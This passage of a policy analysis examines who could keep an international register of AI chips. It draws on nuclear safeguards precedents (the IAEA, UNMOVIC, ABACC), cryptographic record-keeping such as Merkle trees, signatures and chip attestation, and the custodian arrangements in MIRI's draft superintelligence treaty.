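
### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

On 10 June 2025, three days before Israel attacked Iran, an unnamed Iranian intelligence source claimed that the IAEA had secretly passed Tehran's confidential letters to Israel and given it the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated (TASS, *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran*). Iran said the proof was in a large store of documents its agents had taken from Israel, and it published some of them.

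Grossi, the agency's head, had already told reporters that he had received no official communication about the seized documents. According to The New Arab's *Information obtained by Iran 'seem to refer' to Israeli nuclear research site*, they seemed to concern Soreq, an Israeli research centre that the agency inspects. Grossi also had a complaint, because the agency had just reported that Iran held confidential IAEA papers.

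The public evidence for Iran's accusation is weak. The papers come from an intelligence service that chose which ones to release, and no independent examiner is known to have authenticated them. If the letters are genuine, Israel could have stolen them in Vienna or Tehran without help from anyone at the agency. An assassin could also have learned some of the names without a leak. A 2007 Security Council sanctions resolution listed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and Fereydoon Abbasi. Attackers wounded Abbasi in 2010 and killed Fakhrizadeh in 2020.

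The accusation still mattered. Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025) reported that in July 2025 an adviser to the speaker of Iran's parliament said Iran would no longer admit Grossi because he had betrayed his mandate. Iran had just suspended cooperation by law, though probably more because of the bombing than the letters. In September 2026 Iran was still complaining publicly that leaks from the agency had helped saboteurs, according to IRNA's *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026).

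Outsiders can rarely disprove a charge that inspectors aided sabotage, and a coincidence is enough to prompt one. In 2012 Abbasi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, told the IAEA's annual conference that saboteurs had blown up power lines to the Fordow enrichment plant, and that inspectors had asked for an unannounced visit the next morning. If a fire broke out at one of State H's data centres a week after an inspection, its government could make a similar accusation, whether or not it believed it.

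### China's questions to Nvidia

Governments may object to a reporting channel before it exists. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip the company designed for the Chinese market. The regulator worried that foreigners could track the chips and switch them off remotely, according to Fortune (2025). The Trump administration had lifted its ban on selling the chip to China about two weeks earlier.

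Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) reported that the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips and said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and shutdown technology was mature. The regulator published no technical evidence about the H20. Nvidia answered that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone control or access them remotely, according to Tang's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor safety risks' in H20 chips* (2025).

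China also wants its companies to buy Chinese processors, so the security worry may have been partly a pretext. But the regulator was right about the direction of American policy. Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American authorities had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. In December 2025, Nvidia made public its software for verifying where its chips are, and in November 2026 it said that some foreign cloud customers would have to install location software. US government auditors can use the software to find chips, but it is not a backdoor, because Nvidia has announced it openly and it doesn't switch chips off.

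China objected to an American channel, so its reaction is weaker evidence of how it would respond to a channel to an international body in which it had a vote. China accepts IAEA cameras at some of its civil nuclear plants. A chip agreement should still avoid routing the signal to the custodian through Nvidia or an American server.

### Which protections have a record

UNSCOM's successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), was an attempt to fix what had gone wrong. The United Nations' *Report of the First Panel* (1999) had recommended in March 1999 that the relationship with intelligence services be "one-way only", so that governments could give information but get none back. UNMOVIC's plan (United Nations, 2000) adopted this rule and made most inspectors UN employees, who could not take instructions from any government. One office received all the intelligence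 governments offered. Its head could share sensitive items only with the chairman and people the chairman named.

UNMOVIC's record is good but short. In January 2003 its chairman, Hans Blix, reported that Iraq had let inspectors into every site they had asked for, promptly in all cases but one (UN News' *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'* (2003)). At his next report, access still covered presidential sites and private homes, and the UN had more than 250 staff from 60 countries in Iraq. No scandal like UNSCOM's has come to light since. But the American army gathering on Iraq's border probably explains the access better than the staff rules do. The new rules also didn't stop Saddam from accusing the inspectors of "purely intelligence work" that January, though he offered no specific evidence (CBS News' *Saddam Sees Spies In Disguise*).

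Limits on staff nationality have worked for years at a time. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran would generally accept IAEA inspectors from countries with which it had diplomatic relations, which kept Americans out. The agency still verified Iran's compliance for years, and Washington relied on its findings until it left the deal for other reasons. A similar limit for chips would exclude more of the needed expertise, because so many of the specialists are American, Taiwanese or Chinese. It also wouldn't cover the analysts at headquarters, who may see more than any inspector.

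Confidentiality rules seem to protect companies' secrets fairly well but politically valuable ones badly. The 1972 template for nuclear safeguards agreements forbids the IAEA to share what it learns with any state or person, except for specific information given to its board and to staff who need it. The OPCW has a classification system and a commission to settle disputes over leaks, and its thousands of inspections at chemical companies have produced no well-known case of a stolen trade secret. But confidential IAEA papers reached Iran, and the agency's restricted reports on Iran regularly appear in the press within hours of reaching member states.

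Need-to-know access limits the damage when the rules fail. Suppose 20 employees can read the whole register and a foreign service has a 2% chance of recruiting each of them in a year. By the whistleblower formula, the chance that the whole register leaks that year is about 33%. If each employee can see only a twentieth of the data, the chance of some leak is still 33%, but one recruit can give away only 5% of the register. A chip registry can be divided this way. The staff who match sellers' serial numbers against operators' receipts don't need addresses, and a separate unit could release addresses only for the sites that inspectors had drawn by lot. States could also submit sealed declarations and open them step by step. Each database would still need administrators, though, and Edward Snowden, who copied a huge number of secret files from the US National Security Agency, was an administrator.

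Managed access has been tried even at a military site. In 2015 the IAEA wanted samples from Parchin, an Iranian base where it suspected past work on nuclear weapons. Iranian staff took the samples themselves while the agency watched through cameras. Critics ridiculed this arrangement, but the samples contained two particles of processed uranium, too few to prove anything. Iran had rebuilt much of the site during the years of delay, and the agency probably lost more evidence to that than to the sampling rules.

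Members can also check the custodian. A college of commissioners advised UNMOVIC, and a unit of the UN Secretariat was to audit it. Neither would necessarily have found a hidden antenna. If Gellman's sources were right, Iraqi technicians who took the relays apart missed it too. For chip monitoring, the custodian could publish the design of each device, deliver several identical units and let State H choose at random which to install and which to dismantle in its own laboratory. Hiding anything in a device would then be risky, because the custodian couldn't know which unit State H would open. Arms control researchers have long proposed this method for warhead inspections, but it has little record in practice.

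Political control is harder to share. The board that oversees the custodian could require a large majority from several regions to dismiss its director, which would have kept Bustani in office. A veto for the strongest members, as in one draft AI treaty, would protect them if the custodian were captured, but they could also use it to block an honest custodian from acting against them.

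## Records held so that no single state can rewrite them

An international custodian is a single organisation with one director and one database, so a state that captures it controls the whole registry. An agreement can reduce this risk by dividing the work among states that distrust each other, so that no state can make a false entry without a rival's help. Argentina and Brazil have divided their nuclear inspections this way since the early 1990s. States can also use cryptography to divide control of the records.

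### Argentines inspect Brazil, and Brazilians inspect Argentina

During the 1970s and early 1980s, military governments in Brazil and Argentina sped up their nuclear programmes, and many experts, especially in the United States, feared that one or both would build a bomb. In 1991 the two countries founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro. Inspectors from each country check the other's nuclear sites.

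The two countries also share the agency's management. Each appoints two of the four members of its governing commission and supplies six of the twelve officials in its secretariat. The secretariat's two top posts alternate between the countries every year. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the agency had 53 Brazilian and 47 Argentine inspectors. They work in their own countries' nuclear industries, and the agency calls them in for particular missions. In 2024 they made 112 inspections, 17 of them unannounced, at about 75 facilities.

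ABACC, the nuclear safeguards agency shared by Brazil and Argentina, is cheap to run. Dunlap (2022), in *ABACC to the future*, puts its budget at about $5 million a year, which the two countries split equally. That is roughly $65,000 a facility, against more than $200,000 for the IAEA on Baker's figures. The comparison makes ABACC look cheaper than it is, because ABACC borrows its inspectors from industry and has no laboratories of its own. Samples from Brazil may go to a laboratory in Argentina, and vice versa.

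ABACC did not replace the two national authorities, which still keep their countries' accounts. *30 years of ABACC* (Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens when the figures don't match. The inspectors give their judgement first, then headquarters reviews it and informs the national authority. If nobody can explain the discrepancy, the secretariat may report it to the commission as an anomaly. The commission takes it up with the country concerned and, if it finds a breach, informs both governments. Half the commission comes from the accused country, so it would be poorly placed to judge the case. But the neighbour's inspectors have seen the site and its commissioners have read the report, so the accused country could hardly keep the matter quiet.

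The IAEA also inspects Argentina and Brazil under a four-party agreement that took effect in 1994. It takes its own measurements and reaches its own conclusions, so if the two countries cheated together, they would still have to deceive the IAEA.

### What the arrangement depends on

In 2014, Dunlap interviewed two ABACC directors, Orpet Peixoto of Brazil and Sonia Fernández Moreno of Argentina, who named three conditions for founding such an agency: compatible technical systems, confidence between the two countries' politicians and armed forces, and a willingness to accept strict inspections. The countries developed the first two over more than a decade. They settled a dispute over river dams in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, and both had returned to civilian government by 1985. A working group then met every month to design common accounts. Fernández Moreno said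 the two countries' engineers came to trust each other first and political leaders followed.

ABACC therefore shows what two states can do after they have decided to stop competing, but it has been less useful as a test of what happens when one of them cheats. The secretariat found no evidence of a breach in 2024, and an ABACC official told the news agency IPS that the system works well because relations between the two countries are very good.

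States that watch each other may also agree to keep others out. In 2004 Brazil put screens around the centrifuges at its Resende plant so that IAEA inspectors couldn't see them, saying it was protecting its technology. The agency accepted a compromise after months of argument. By 2025 neither Argentina nor Brazil had signed the Additional Protocol, which would give the IAEA wider rights in both countries.

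For chips, reciprocity would ease one problem with access. If State H held up a visa for an inspector from its rival, the rival could hold up one in return, and each would know this in advance. But reciprocity may not keep inspections going, since they stopped on both sides in the New START dispute.

The United States and China would find ABACC harder to copy than two middle-sized neighbours would. ABACC relies on people from the industry, and a Chinese cloud engineer who inspected an American data centre would learn a great deal about a competitor. The two sides are also unequal, since American companies hold over ten times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones. Dunlap thinks an agency like ABACC is unlikely to work between two rivals when only one has nuclear weapons, though he wonders whether India and Pakistan, which both have them, could manage it.

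### Hashes and commitments

Two rival states that can't share inspectors could still hold the same records. The first tool they need is a hash function, a published formula that turns any file into a string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one digit of one serial number gives a completely different one. Nobody has found two files with the same SHA-256 hash, and a brute-force search would take about 2^128 attempts.

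Suppose State H gives every other member a hash of its register on 1 January, which is a 32-byte value computed from the register's contents. If it shows inspectors the January register in June, they can recompute the hash and compare the two. If a ministry has altered even one entry, the hashes won't match.

A plain hash is bad at hiding facts that people can guess. If State H published the hash of the number of chips at one site, a rival with a laptop could hash every number from 0 to 300,000 in about a second and look for the match. State H can prevent this by adding a long random number, which turns the hash into a commitment:

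commitment = hash(entry + random number)

State H publishes the commitment and keeps the entry and the random number secret. To open the commitment later, it reveals both, and anyone can recompute the hash to check them. State H can't substitute a different entry, because it would need to find a second input with the same hash.

### A log that only grows

If State H published one hash for the whole register, it would have to show inspectors all 300,000 entries to prove anything about one of them. A Merkle tree, devised by the American cryptographer Ralph Merkle in the 1970s, avoids this problem. The keeper hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until a single hash, the root, remains. A register of 300,000 entries takes 19 rounds of pairing, because 300,000 is between 2^18 (262,144) and 2^19 (524,288).

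To prove that a chip is in the register, State H hands over the chip's entry and the neighbouring hash from each round. The inspector combines them in order and checks that the result equals the published root. The proof contains 19 hashes:

19 × 32 bytes = 608 bytes

The entry and its random number add a little more. At 200 bytes an entry, the whole register would take 60 megabytes. Each doubling of the register adds only one hash to each proof, so a register of Baker's 2.5 billion chips would need 32 hashes per proof, or about a kilobyte.

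A registry should be append-only, meaning its keeper adds entries at the end and never deletes any. When a chip breaks, the keeper leaves the old entry alone and adds a new one recording the breakage. The keeper publishes a new root every day and can prove, with another short list of hashes, that yesterday's log is the beginning of today's. If somebody has changed an entry from last year, the keeper can't produce such a list.

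The web already relies on logs like this. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate from one of many certificate companies, which record the certificates they issue in public append-only logs. In 2015 Google found in the logs that a subsidiary of the security company Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without Google's permission. Symantec had not intended anyone outside the company to see it.

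A dishonest keeper can still cheat effectively in one way, by maintaining two internally consistent logs and showing one to inspectors and the other to neighbouring states. The defence is to ensure that everyone sees the same root hash. Since 1995 the American company Surety has printed a weekly hash of its customers' documents in the classified pages of the *New York Times*, so a forger would have to alter every library's copy. Members of a chip registry could send each other the root hashes they receive and compare them.

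### Requiring several signatures

A log stops State H from changing an entry but not from adding a false one. The registry can make false entries harder to add by using digital signatures. Each party keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce the party's signature, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

The registry's rules would then specify whose signatures each kind of entry needs. An import could need the seller's and the operator's, a sale to State J could need the buyer's, and an entry that scrapped a chip could need an inspector's. Every member would run software that rejects entries with missing signatures. State H could no longer invent 20,000 breakages using only a ministry official's password. It would also have to persuade or deceive a foreign inspector into signing each entry, though once would be enough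 if the inspector signed in bulk without checking.

### A declaration that opens in steps

State H might not want to make a complete declaration because it would also be a list of targets. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, proposed a solution for North Korea. The United States wanted a full list of nuclear sites early in the talks, but North Korea feared that the list would be used to plan an air attack if the talks collapsed. Under the proposed scheme, North Korea would write the full declaration, keep it, and give the United States only the root of a Merkle tree, which would fit on a slip of paper.

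Philippe and colleagues give every place in the country its own position in the tree. Their grid has 151,200 points, spaced one minute of latitude and longitude apart, or roughly a mile. The binary numbers of a point's row and column, written one after the other, make an 18-digit key, and each digit determines whether the path from the root turns left or right. The path ends at a commitment either to information about a site or to a statement that there is none. Outsiders can't tell the two apart, so they can't count the sites. Philippe and colleagues expected 100 to 200 real ones.

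Each site's information has layers. The outer message gives the facility's type, coordinates and status, and includes the hash of an inner message. The inner message gives the numbers of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium. North Korea could open the outer layer to show that it had included a site, and open the inner layer just before an inspection. The outer message also contains a random number from the inspectors, which proves that North Korea made the commitment after receiving it.

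If the Americans suspected an undeclared site, they would name its coordinates and North Korea would have to open that position. If North Korea had included the site, both sides would wait for an inspection, and if it had not, inspectors would go and look. North Korea couldn't add the site after hearing the question, because the Americans would already have the root. For the same reason, State H couldn't quietly add a hidden warehouse after learning that inspectors suspected it.

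The scheme still relies on inspectors to find out whether a declaration is complete, as Philippe and colleagues acknowledge. If State H opened a position marked "no site" and then refused the visit, cryptography could not show whether a site existed there. Governments might also hesitate to demand the visit, as they have with challenge inspections for chemical weapons.

State H could also declare too much, committing to an imaginary data centre at every warehouse inspectors might ask about so that it could always say the site was on the list. An agreement could limit this by requiring State H to publish its number of sites and total number of chips at the start. A zero-knowledge proof, a method from the 1980s for proving that hidden data obey a rule without revealing the data, could then show that the sealed entries add up to the published total. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*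 (2025) considers the same method for showing that changes to a warhead register comply with a treaty.

Chips also fit the scheme less well than warheads because they move often. Philippe and colleagues assume a freeze, in which North Korea agrees not to move weapons between sites and satellites watch for lorries. Data centres replace failed chips all the time, so State H would have to publish a new root every day. Opening sites slowly is also riskier for chips than for warheads. If State H opened five of its 40 declared sites every three months, inspectors would need two years to see them all, and a forbidden training run could be over in three months. If one site's entry were false, five sites chosen at random would include it only 12.5% of the time. Inspectors would do better to open 20 at once, even though this reveals more information.

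Commitments would also let sellers withhold their serial-number lists until State H has declared its chips, and State H would have no grounds to suspect that the sellers' governments had edited the lists afterwards. If both sides exchanged roots on the same day and revealed the lists behind them a week later, neither could adjust its list to suit the other's.

A registry would last for decades, and hash functions don't always stay secure that long. In 2017 researchers produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older standard. Philippe and colleagues suggest that each side choose a function it trusts and that the registry combine them, since a good combination stays secure as long as either function does. The United States could choose SHA-256 and China could choose SM3, its own national standard.

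### Finland's shared ledger

Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, has tried out a shared ledger for nuclear accounts with the Stimson Center, an American research institute, and the University of New South Wales in Australia. They launched the prototype, a version of the regulator's existing SAFKA database called SLAFKA, in Helsinki on 10 March 2020.

A Stimson Center report describes weaknesses in Finland's existing system of nuclear material accounting. Finnish operators report to both the European Commission, under Euratom's rules, and STUK, the national regulator, and the IAEA also receives accounts. The three inspectorates did not compare the balances in their databases, so an error could go unnoticed for a long time. Operators e-mailed their reports to the Commission without encryption, and STUK staff ran a script by hand to match domestic shipments with receipts. Finland is also preparing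 to bury spent fuel more than 400 metres underground, where nobody will be able to count it again. The repository is due to receive fuel for about a century, and for most of that time the records will be the main evidence of what is buried there.

SLAFKA is a blockchain, a log that groups entries into blocks, each containing the hash of the block before. Only invited members can join, and they hold copies of the log. When a plant ships a batch of fuel, its software proposes an entry, designated members check it against the agreed rules, and then all the copies change together. The receiving plant records the arrival. In Stimson Center's *SLAFKA Tutorial*, only the regulator can mark a batch as verified, after a physical inspection. According to Stimson Center's *Launching SLAFKA*, a plant can see only the material it holds or is about to receive, while the regulator can see everything.

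The prototype showed that confidential nuclear accounts can run on a shared log, with different members seeing different entries through an ordinary web browser. A chip registry would need this confidentiality, since cloud companies would not join if competitors could see their purchases. But nobody tested the prototype against a regulator who wanted to cheat. If State H's ministry had the regulator's role, it could mark 5,000 nonexistent chips as verified, and every copy of the log would contain the same false entry. A chip registry should therefore give the power to verify entries to the international inspectorate.

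The Stimson Center also concedes that a conventional central database can do much of what a distributed one does. Finland's operators presumably trust STUK, so they gain mostly convenience. A distributed database is worth more to members who wouldn't trust any one of themselves to run a central one, but such members may also be slow to join. The Stimson report cited TradeLens, a shipping ledger run by IBM and the shipping company Maersk, as an example of the technology in use. The two companies announced in November 2022 that they would close it because it had not achieved the industry-wide cooperation it needed.

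### How many custodians, and whose

Extra copies protect a registry only if different people control them. Suppose three custodians each hold a copy and sign entries, and each has a 0.1 chance of coming under a cheating state's control. (The figure is invented, since nobody has measured this.) If the three are independent, the chance that the state controls a majority is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

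and the chance that it controls all three is 0.1³, or 0.001. It might seem best to require all three signatures, but then a single captured custodian could block true entries, such as a seller's report that 5,000 chips had reached State H. The chance that at least one of the three is captured is 1 − 0.9³, or 0.271.

| Signatures required | Chance that the state can approve a false entry | Chance that it can block a true one |
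|---|---|---|
| One, from a single custodian | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Two of three | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| All three | 0.001 | 0.271 |

Requiring two of three signatures looks like a sensible general rule. The registry could require all three before it records a chip as broken or out of the country, because a cheating state usually wants chips removed from its account. An honest state would sometimes have broken chips remain on its account for a few weeks, which it could tolerate.

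These figures hold only if the custodians are independent. If one government controls all three, they are captured together, and the chance of capture stays near 0.1 under every rule in the table. A university, a telecoms regulator and a private data company in State H are separate organisations, but one ministry can give orders to all of them. If there is a 2% chance that one government secretly runs all three, and they are otherwise independent, the chance that a state controls all three is about 0.021, or 21 times as high as before. The chance of a captured majority rises to about 0.047.

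The custodians also shouldn't run the same software on the same company's servers, because a hacker who found one flaw could then enter all three. Rivals are the best choice because they seldom conspire, so one copy could be held in Washington, another in Beijing and a third by an international body. But rivals can have interests in common. The US and Chinese governments might both be content to leave military chips out of the registry, much as Argentina and Brazil have both stayed out of the Additional Protocol.

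### Entries from the factory, confirmed by the chip

Signatures show who made an entry, but a person can sign something false. For some entries the chip itself can supply evidence, through attestation. The procedure would work like this:

1. During manufacture, the maker puts a secret key in the chip and enters the serial number and matching public key in the log, under its own signature.
2. After the chip arrives in State H, the registry sends it a random number.
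3. The chip signs the number with its secret key, and the registry checks the signature against the public key in the log.
4. The registry records the date and, if a trusted server nearby has timed the reply, the chip's rough location.

The dummy servers in the Super Micro case would have failed at the third step, regardless of their stickers. A recording of an old reply would also fail, because the random number is new each time.

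Avellar and Grunewald include timed replies among the measures that governments could introduce in about a year, because the method uses attestation features that chips already have. They expect it to be highly effective, although nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls. They also point out that it reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Chips without power cannot reply, so the registry should set a deadline, such as 60 days after the sale, for each chip's first reply. The method is weaker for older chips. When Nvidia introduced its location software in December 2025, Reuters reported that it would come first to Blackwell chips, which have stronger attestation features than the H100's generation. Most of State H's 300,000 chips might be from the older generations.

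The main security problem, Scher and Thiergart explain, is that somebody might extract the secret key. Anyone with the key could have a laptop answer in the chip's place, from the right building, while the chip worked somewhere else. In October 2025 American researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted attestation keys from current Intel server processors using less than $1,000 of equipment. Those were not the keys inside Nvidia's chips, but State H would have more money and would have the chips in its own laboratories for years.

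If State H wanted to disguise the absence of 10,000 chips, stealing their keys in bulk from the manufacturer would be faster than extracting them one at a time. In 2015 The Intercept reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that British and American spies had broken into Gemalto, a maker of SIM cards, to get the keys that protect phone calls. Gemalto concluded that an intrusion had probably occurred, but denied that the spies had taken keys on a massive scale. A chip is safer if it generates its own key and never releases it, because the factory then has no list to steal.

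Recording what a chip has done is much further off than confirming its identity. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and concludes that those a treaty needs most, including a meter that counts a chip's operations, are the least mature. The H100 already has such counters, but its designers meant them for debugging, and anyone with access to the chip's basic software can reach them.

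Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If the work started in December 2026, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari warns that by then chip manufacturing may be too dispersed to make such hardware universal. Ansari also argues that the hardware need only be tamper-evident, like the IAEA's seals. This seems more realistic than a chip that no state can open, provided that inspectors can take chips away and examine them.

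### An unaltered record of a false declaration

Every tool here protects an entry after somebody has made it. Suppose State H declares 280,000 chips and omits 20,000 made at home. It can supply a correct 608-byte proof for each declared chip, and the root of the false register will look as random as the root of a true one. State H can also order its operators to sign false reports, and their signatures will be genuine. The Moscow laboratory entered negative results for protected athletes from the start, so a perfect log would have exposed the later deletions but preserved the false negatives.

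A log does make a false declaration harder to explain away. If the registry sorts its entries by serial number, State H can prove that a number is missing by showing the two entries on either side of the gap, which takes two proofs totaling 1,216 bytes. If a whistleblower supplied serial numbers from a hidden rack, State H would have to prove that it had declared those chips or admit that it had not. It could still say that it had forgotten to declare them, but it couldn't claim that a computer fault had deleted the entries, and it couldn't add them unnoticed, because new entries would carry the date they were added.

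The manufacturer's entries add little for chips that State H makes itself, because its own factory would install the secret keys and decide which public keys to register. Unless inspectors were in the factory, the 20,000 missing chips could leave it without their public keys ever being registered in the log.

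## Who would keep the register under current proposals for AI chips

Most proposals for tracking AI chips describe what a register should contain in more detail than who should keep it. The main exception is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. MIRI expects a catastrophe if anyone uses today's methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would prevent this by banning large training runs and some research, and it depends on governments knowing where nearly all AI chips are.

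The draft has two versions. An international agency keeps the register in one, while the United States and China control the process in the other. The rules on what states must report are almost the same in both.

### What each state would have to register

Both versions cover any cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, work on the same task or share a network faster than 25 gigabits per second. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would count. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold partly because 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, the treaty's limit for a training run. They also think clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

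Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state must find its clusters, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register gives the location, type and quantity of the chips, the connections between them and, "where available", their serial numbers. The state then submits an updated register at least every 90 days. Owners keep their chips, and large data centres stay in place. Smaller clusters may have to move into a bigger building, where their owners would use them remotely.

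The words "where available" could let State H leave out serial numbers for the 60,000 chips from its own factory. Inspectors would then struggle to tell whether they had seen the same chips at two sites.

The 120-day deadline also looks too short given the schedule in the paper's appendix. Under that schedule, governments would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but would have two years to register the rest. Even an honest state's first register would therefore have gaps, so State H could pass off a missing cluster of 50 chips as an oversight, though it would have more trouble explaining a missing cluster of 20,000.

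A state must give 14 days' notice before it moves chips within the country or abroad. In an emergency it can move them first and report afterwards. Broken chips stay on the register as working chips until inspectors certify their destruction. This would stop State H from writing off 20,000 healthy chips in a later year, but it could still claim that they broke before the treaty began.

The fourteen-day period would make repairs awkward. At the 0.45% yearly replacement rate reported for one fleet, State H's 280,000 declared chips would need three or four replacements a day. If faults occurred at the rate Meta's suggest and each one destroyed a chip, State H would need about 70 a day. Data centres would therefore have to keep registered spares on site.

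### A council of the United States and China

The November 2025 paper proposes that states send their registers to a Coalition Technical Body. An Executive Council appoints and can recall the body's director, and the council's only initial members are the United States and China. They decide by consensus, and each can veto any decision of the technical body. The body must approve every transfer of chips in advance. There is a presumption of approval for sales between members, but the veto would apparently still let Beijing block a sale of Nvidia chips to Japan.

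The technical body must pass everything it receives, including every register, to the governments of the United States and China. It mainly coordinates, while member states inspect and monitor. The two countries also each run a separate verification effort that draws on their intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues believe that both would insist on their own analysis anyway.

This comes close to having rivals hold copies of the same record. State H's ministry couldn't quietly change last year's figures, because Washington and Beijing would both have the old ones. The technical body's copy adds less protection, since the same two governments choose its director.

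But State H would be giving a list of targets to the two strongest military powers, and the paper doesn't promise that State H would see their registers in return. The treaty also lets members attack data centres as a last resort to stop superintelligence, and its commentary lists as an advantage that concentrated chips are easier to disable. That commentary would confirm a government's fear that the register would be used to guide bombers.

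Taiwan is a separate difficulty because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA's safeguards arrangement, under which it inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants through a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Without a similar agreement for chips, the register would lack factory records, its best source on new chips.

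### The version with an international agency

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The draft would have states set up an International Superintelligence Agency to receive the registers, monitor how states gather their chips into declared sites, and certify the destruction of old chips. Members could not sell or transfer chips without the agency's authorisation, and the agency would have to be given the chance to observe each transfer.

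Every member has a vote in the agency's conference. Its executive council has 15 members, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members, and none has a veto. A majority can approve a challenge inspection, and two thirds can appoint or dismiss the director. The agency keeps declared training runs confidential unless it finds a violation, whereas the technical body in the paper shares them with Washington and Beijing.

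The agency is a stronger check than the technical body, but in both versions the state collects the information from its companies and writes the register, so neither is direct international custody. Neither requires data centre operators to report directly to the international body, as nuclear operators must report to Euratom, and neither makes clear whose figure counts while a state and the inspectors disagree.

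The paper appears to have grown out of the agency version, since one passage still refers to "an International Superintelligence Agency" that it doesn't otherwise create. The paper explains the two-member council as a reflection of geopolitical realities, and it is probably right that neither power would let 13 other governments decide on inspections of its data centres.

Nothing published in 2026 seems to have changed this. MIRI's May *Summary* of the draft describes the same council and technical body. Scher and colleagues' abstract, published in conference proceedings in July, still describes a coalition led by the United States and China.

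### State H under the draft treaty

The paper's commentary concedes the main weakness, that gathering chips into declared sites "may not be sufficient" if a country "could purposefully undermine its own domestic centralization efforts". The commentary from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concedes the same about checks by the international agency. Changing the custodian therefore did not remove the problem, and both versions rely on intelligence gathering and challenge inspections as a backup.

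**False records.** State H would submit a register of 280,000 chips under either version. To check it, Scher and colleagues would collect several years of sales records from chip makers, server builders and distributors. They suggest that international inspectors could check samples of these records instead of all of them. That would be enough if the sample came from the sellers' lists. Suppose State H had hidden 20,000 of its 240,000 imported chips. If inspectors drew 100 serial numbers at random from the sellers' lists and looked for each in State H's register, the chance that all 100 would be there is

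(1 − 20,000/240,000)^100 ≈ 0.00017

or about one in 6,000.

Smuggling makes the sellers' lists less useful for China, the country that matters most. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s have already been smuggled there. With a range that wide, American inspectors couldn't tell whether an honest Chinese register was complete.

For chips that State H makes itself, the treaty would put monitors in every chip factory and in the plants that make memory and assemble finished processors. It would halt production wherever monitoring was impossible. This would work well for future output but would not cover the 20,000 chips already in the warehouse.

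A compromised official at the technical body could not easily hide a discrepancy, since Washington and Beijing would have the same files. Bribery would be more useful in the version with an international agency, where fewer outsiders would see the evidence.

Whistleblowers may be worse off under the paper's version. It gives them strong formal protection, including asylum for their families, and makes retaliation a violation of the treaty. The technical body may disclose a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary, but another clause obliges it to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. The draft has no rule on which clause prevails. An engineer in a Chinese state laboratory who reported hidden chips would have to trust the body to put the confidentiality clause first.

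At declared sites, the treaty requires inspectors or their equipment to be present at all times, and chips must be switched off if inspectors can't verify their use, so State H would gain nothing by delaying inspectors there. Military and intelligence sites may get lighter checks, with less physical access for foreign inspectors. The paper admits that some members might see this as unfair. The lighter checks would also give State H a reason to put more of its halls under military control.

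The host must admit a challenge inspection of an undeclared site within 24 hours of the council's call. That is much faster than under the Chemical Weapons Convention, though State H's hidden chips would pass the treaty's training limit in about 28 hours, or about 14 hours under the proposal's assumption of 8-bit arithmetic. The host must also approve the inspectors. Standing lists of approved inspectors would help, but State H could keep specialists off the list from the start.

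Each country can receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year. If satellite images and tips pointed to 200 suspicious warehouses in State H, and the chips were in one of them, inspecting 20 at random would give a 10% chance of finding the chips that year.

The larger obstacle is the vote, because under the paper's version a challenge inspection needs the consent of both the United States and China. Either country could block a visit to State H if it were State H or a close ally. In the version with the agency, eight of the 15 council members could order an inspection in either country.

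The paper gives members no such veto over force. A member with credible evidence that another is trying to build superintelligence may impose sanctions, sabotage the other's computers or, as a last resort, bomb the site, and the council reviews the action afterwards. China could therefore veto an American request to inspect a Chinese warehouse, but not an American decision to attack it. This seems backwards, because an inspection could show that the warehouse was harmless.

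### Baker's accounts and Shavit's directory

Baker's 2023 scheme resembles nuclear accounting. States would tell "some international organization" the location, technical specifications and unique identifier of each cutting-edge AI chip, and keep this information current. Baker describes the scheme to show that reliable checks could mostly use methods that have worked in nuclear arms control, and he says explicitly that it is not a policy suggestion.

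No one would have to approve transfers, but a state could keep data centre chips only in factories, data centres, storage sites and destruction sites, or in transit between them for a limited time. Any chip found elsewhere would be a violation, whatever the explanation. Cameras could monitor chips in transit.

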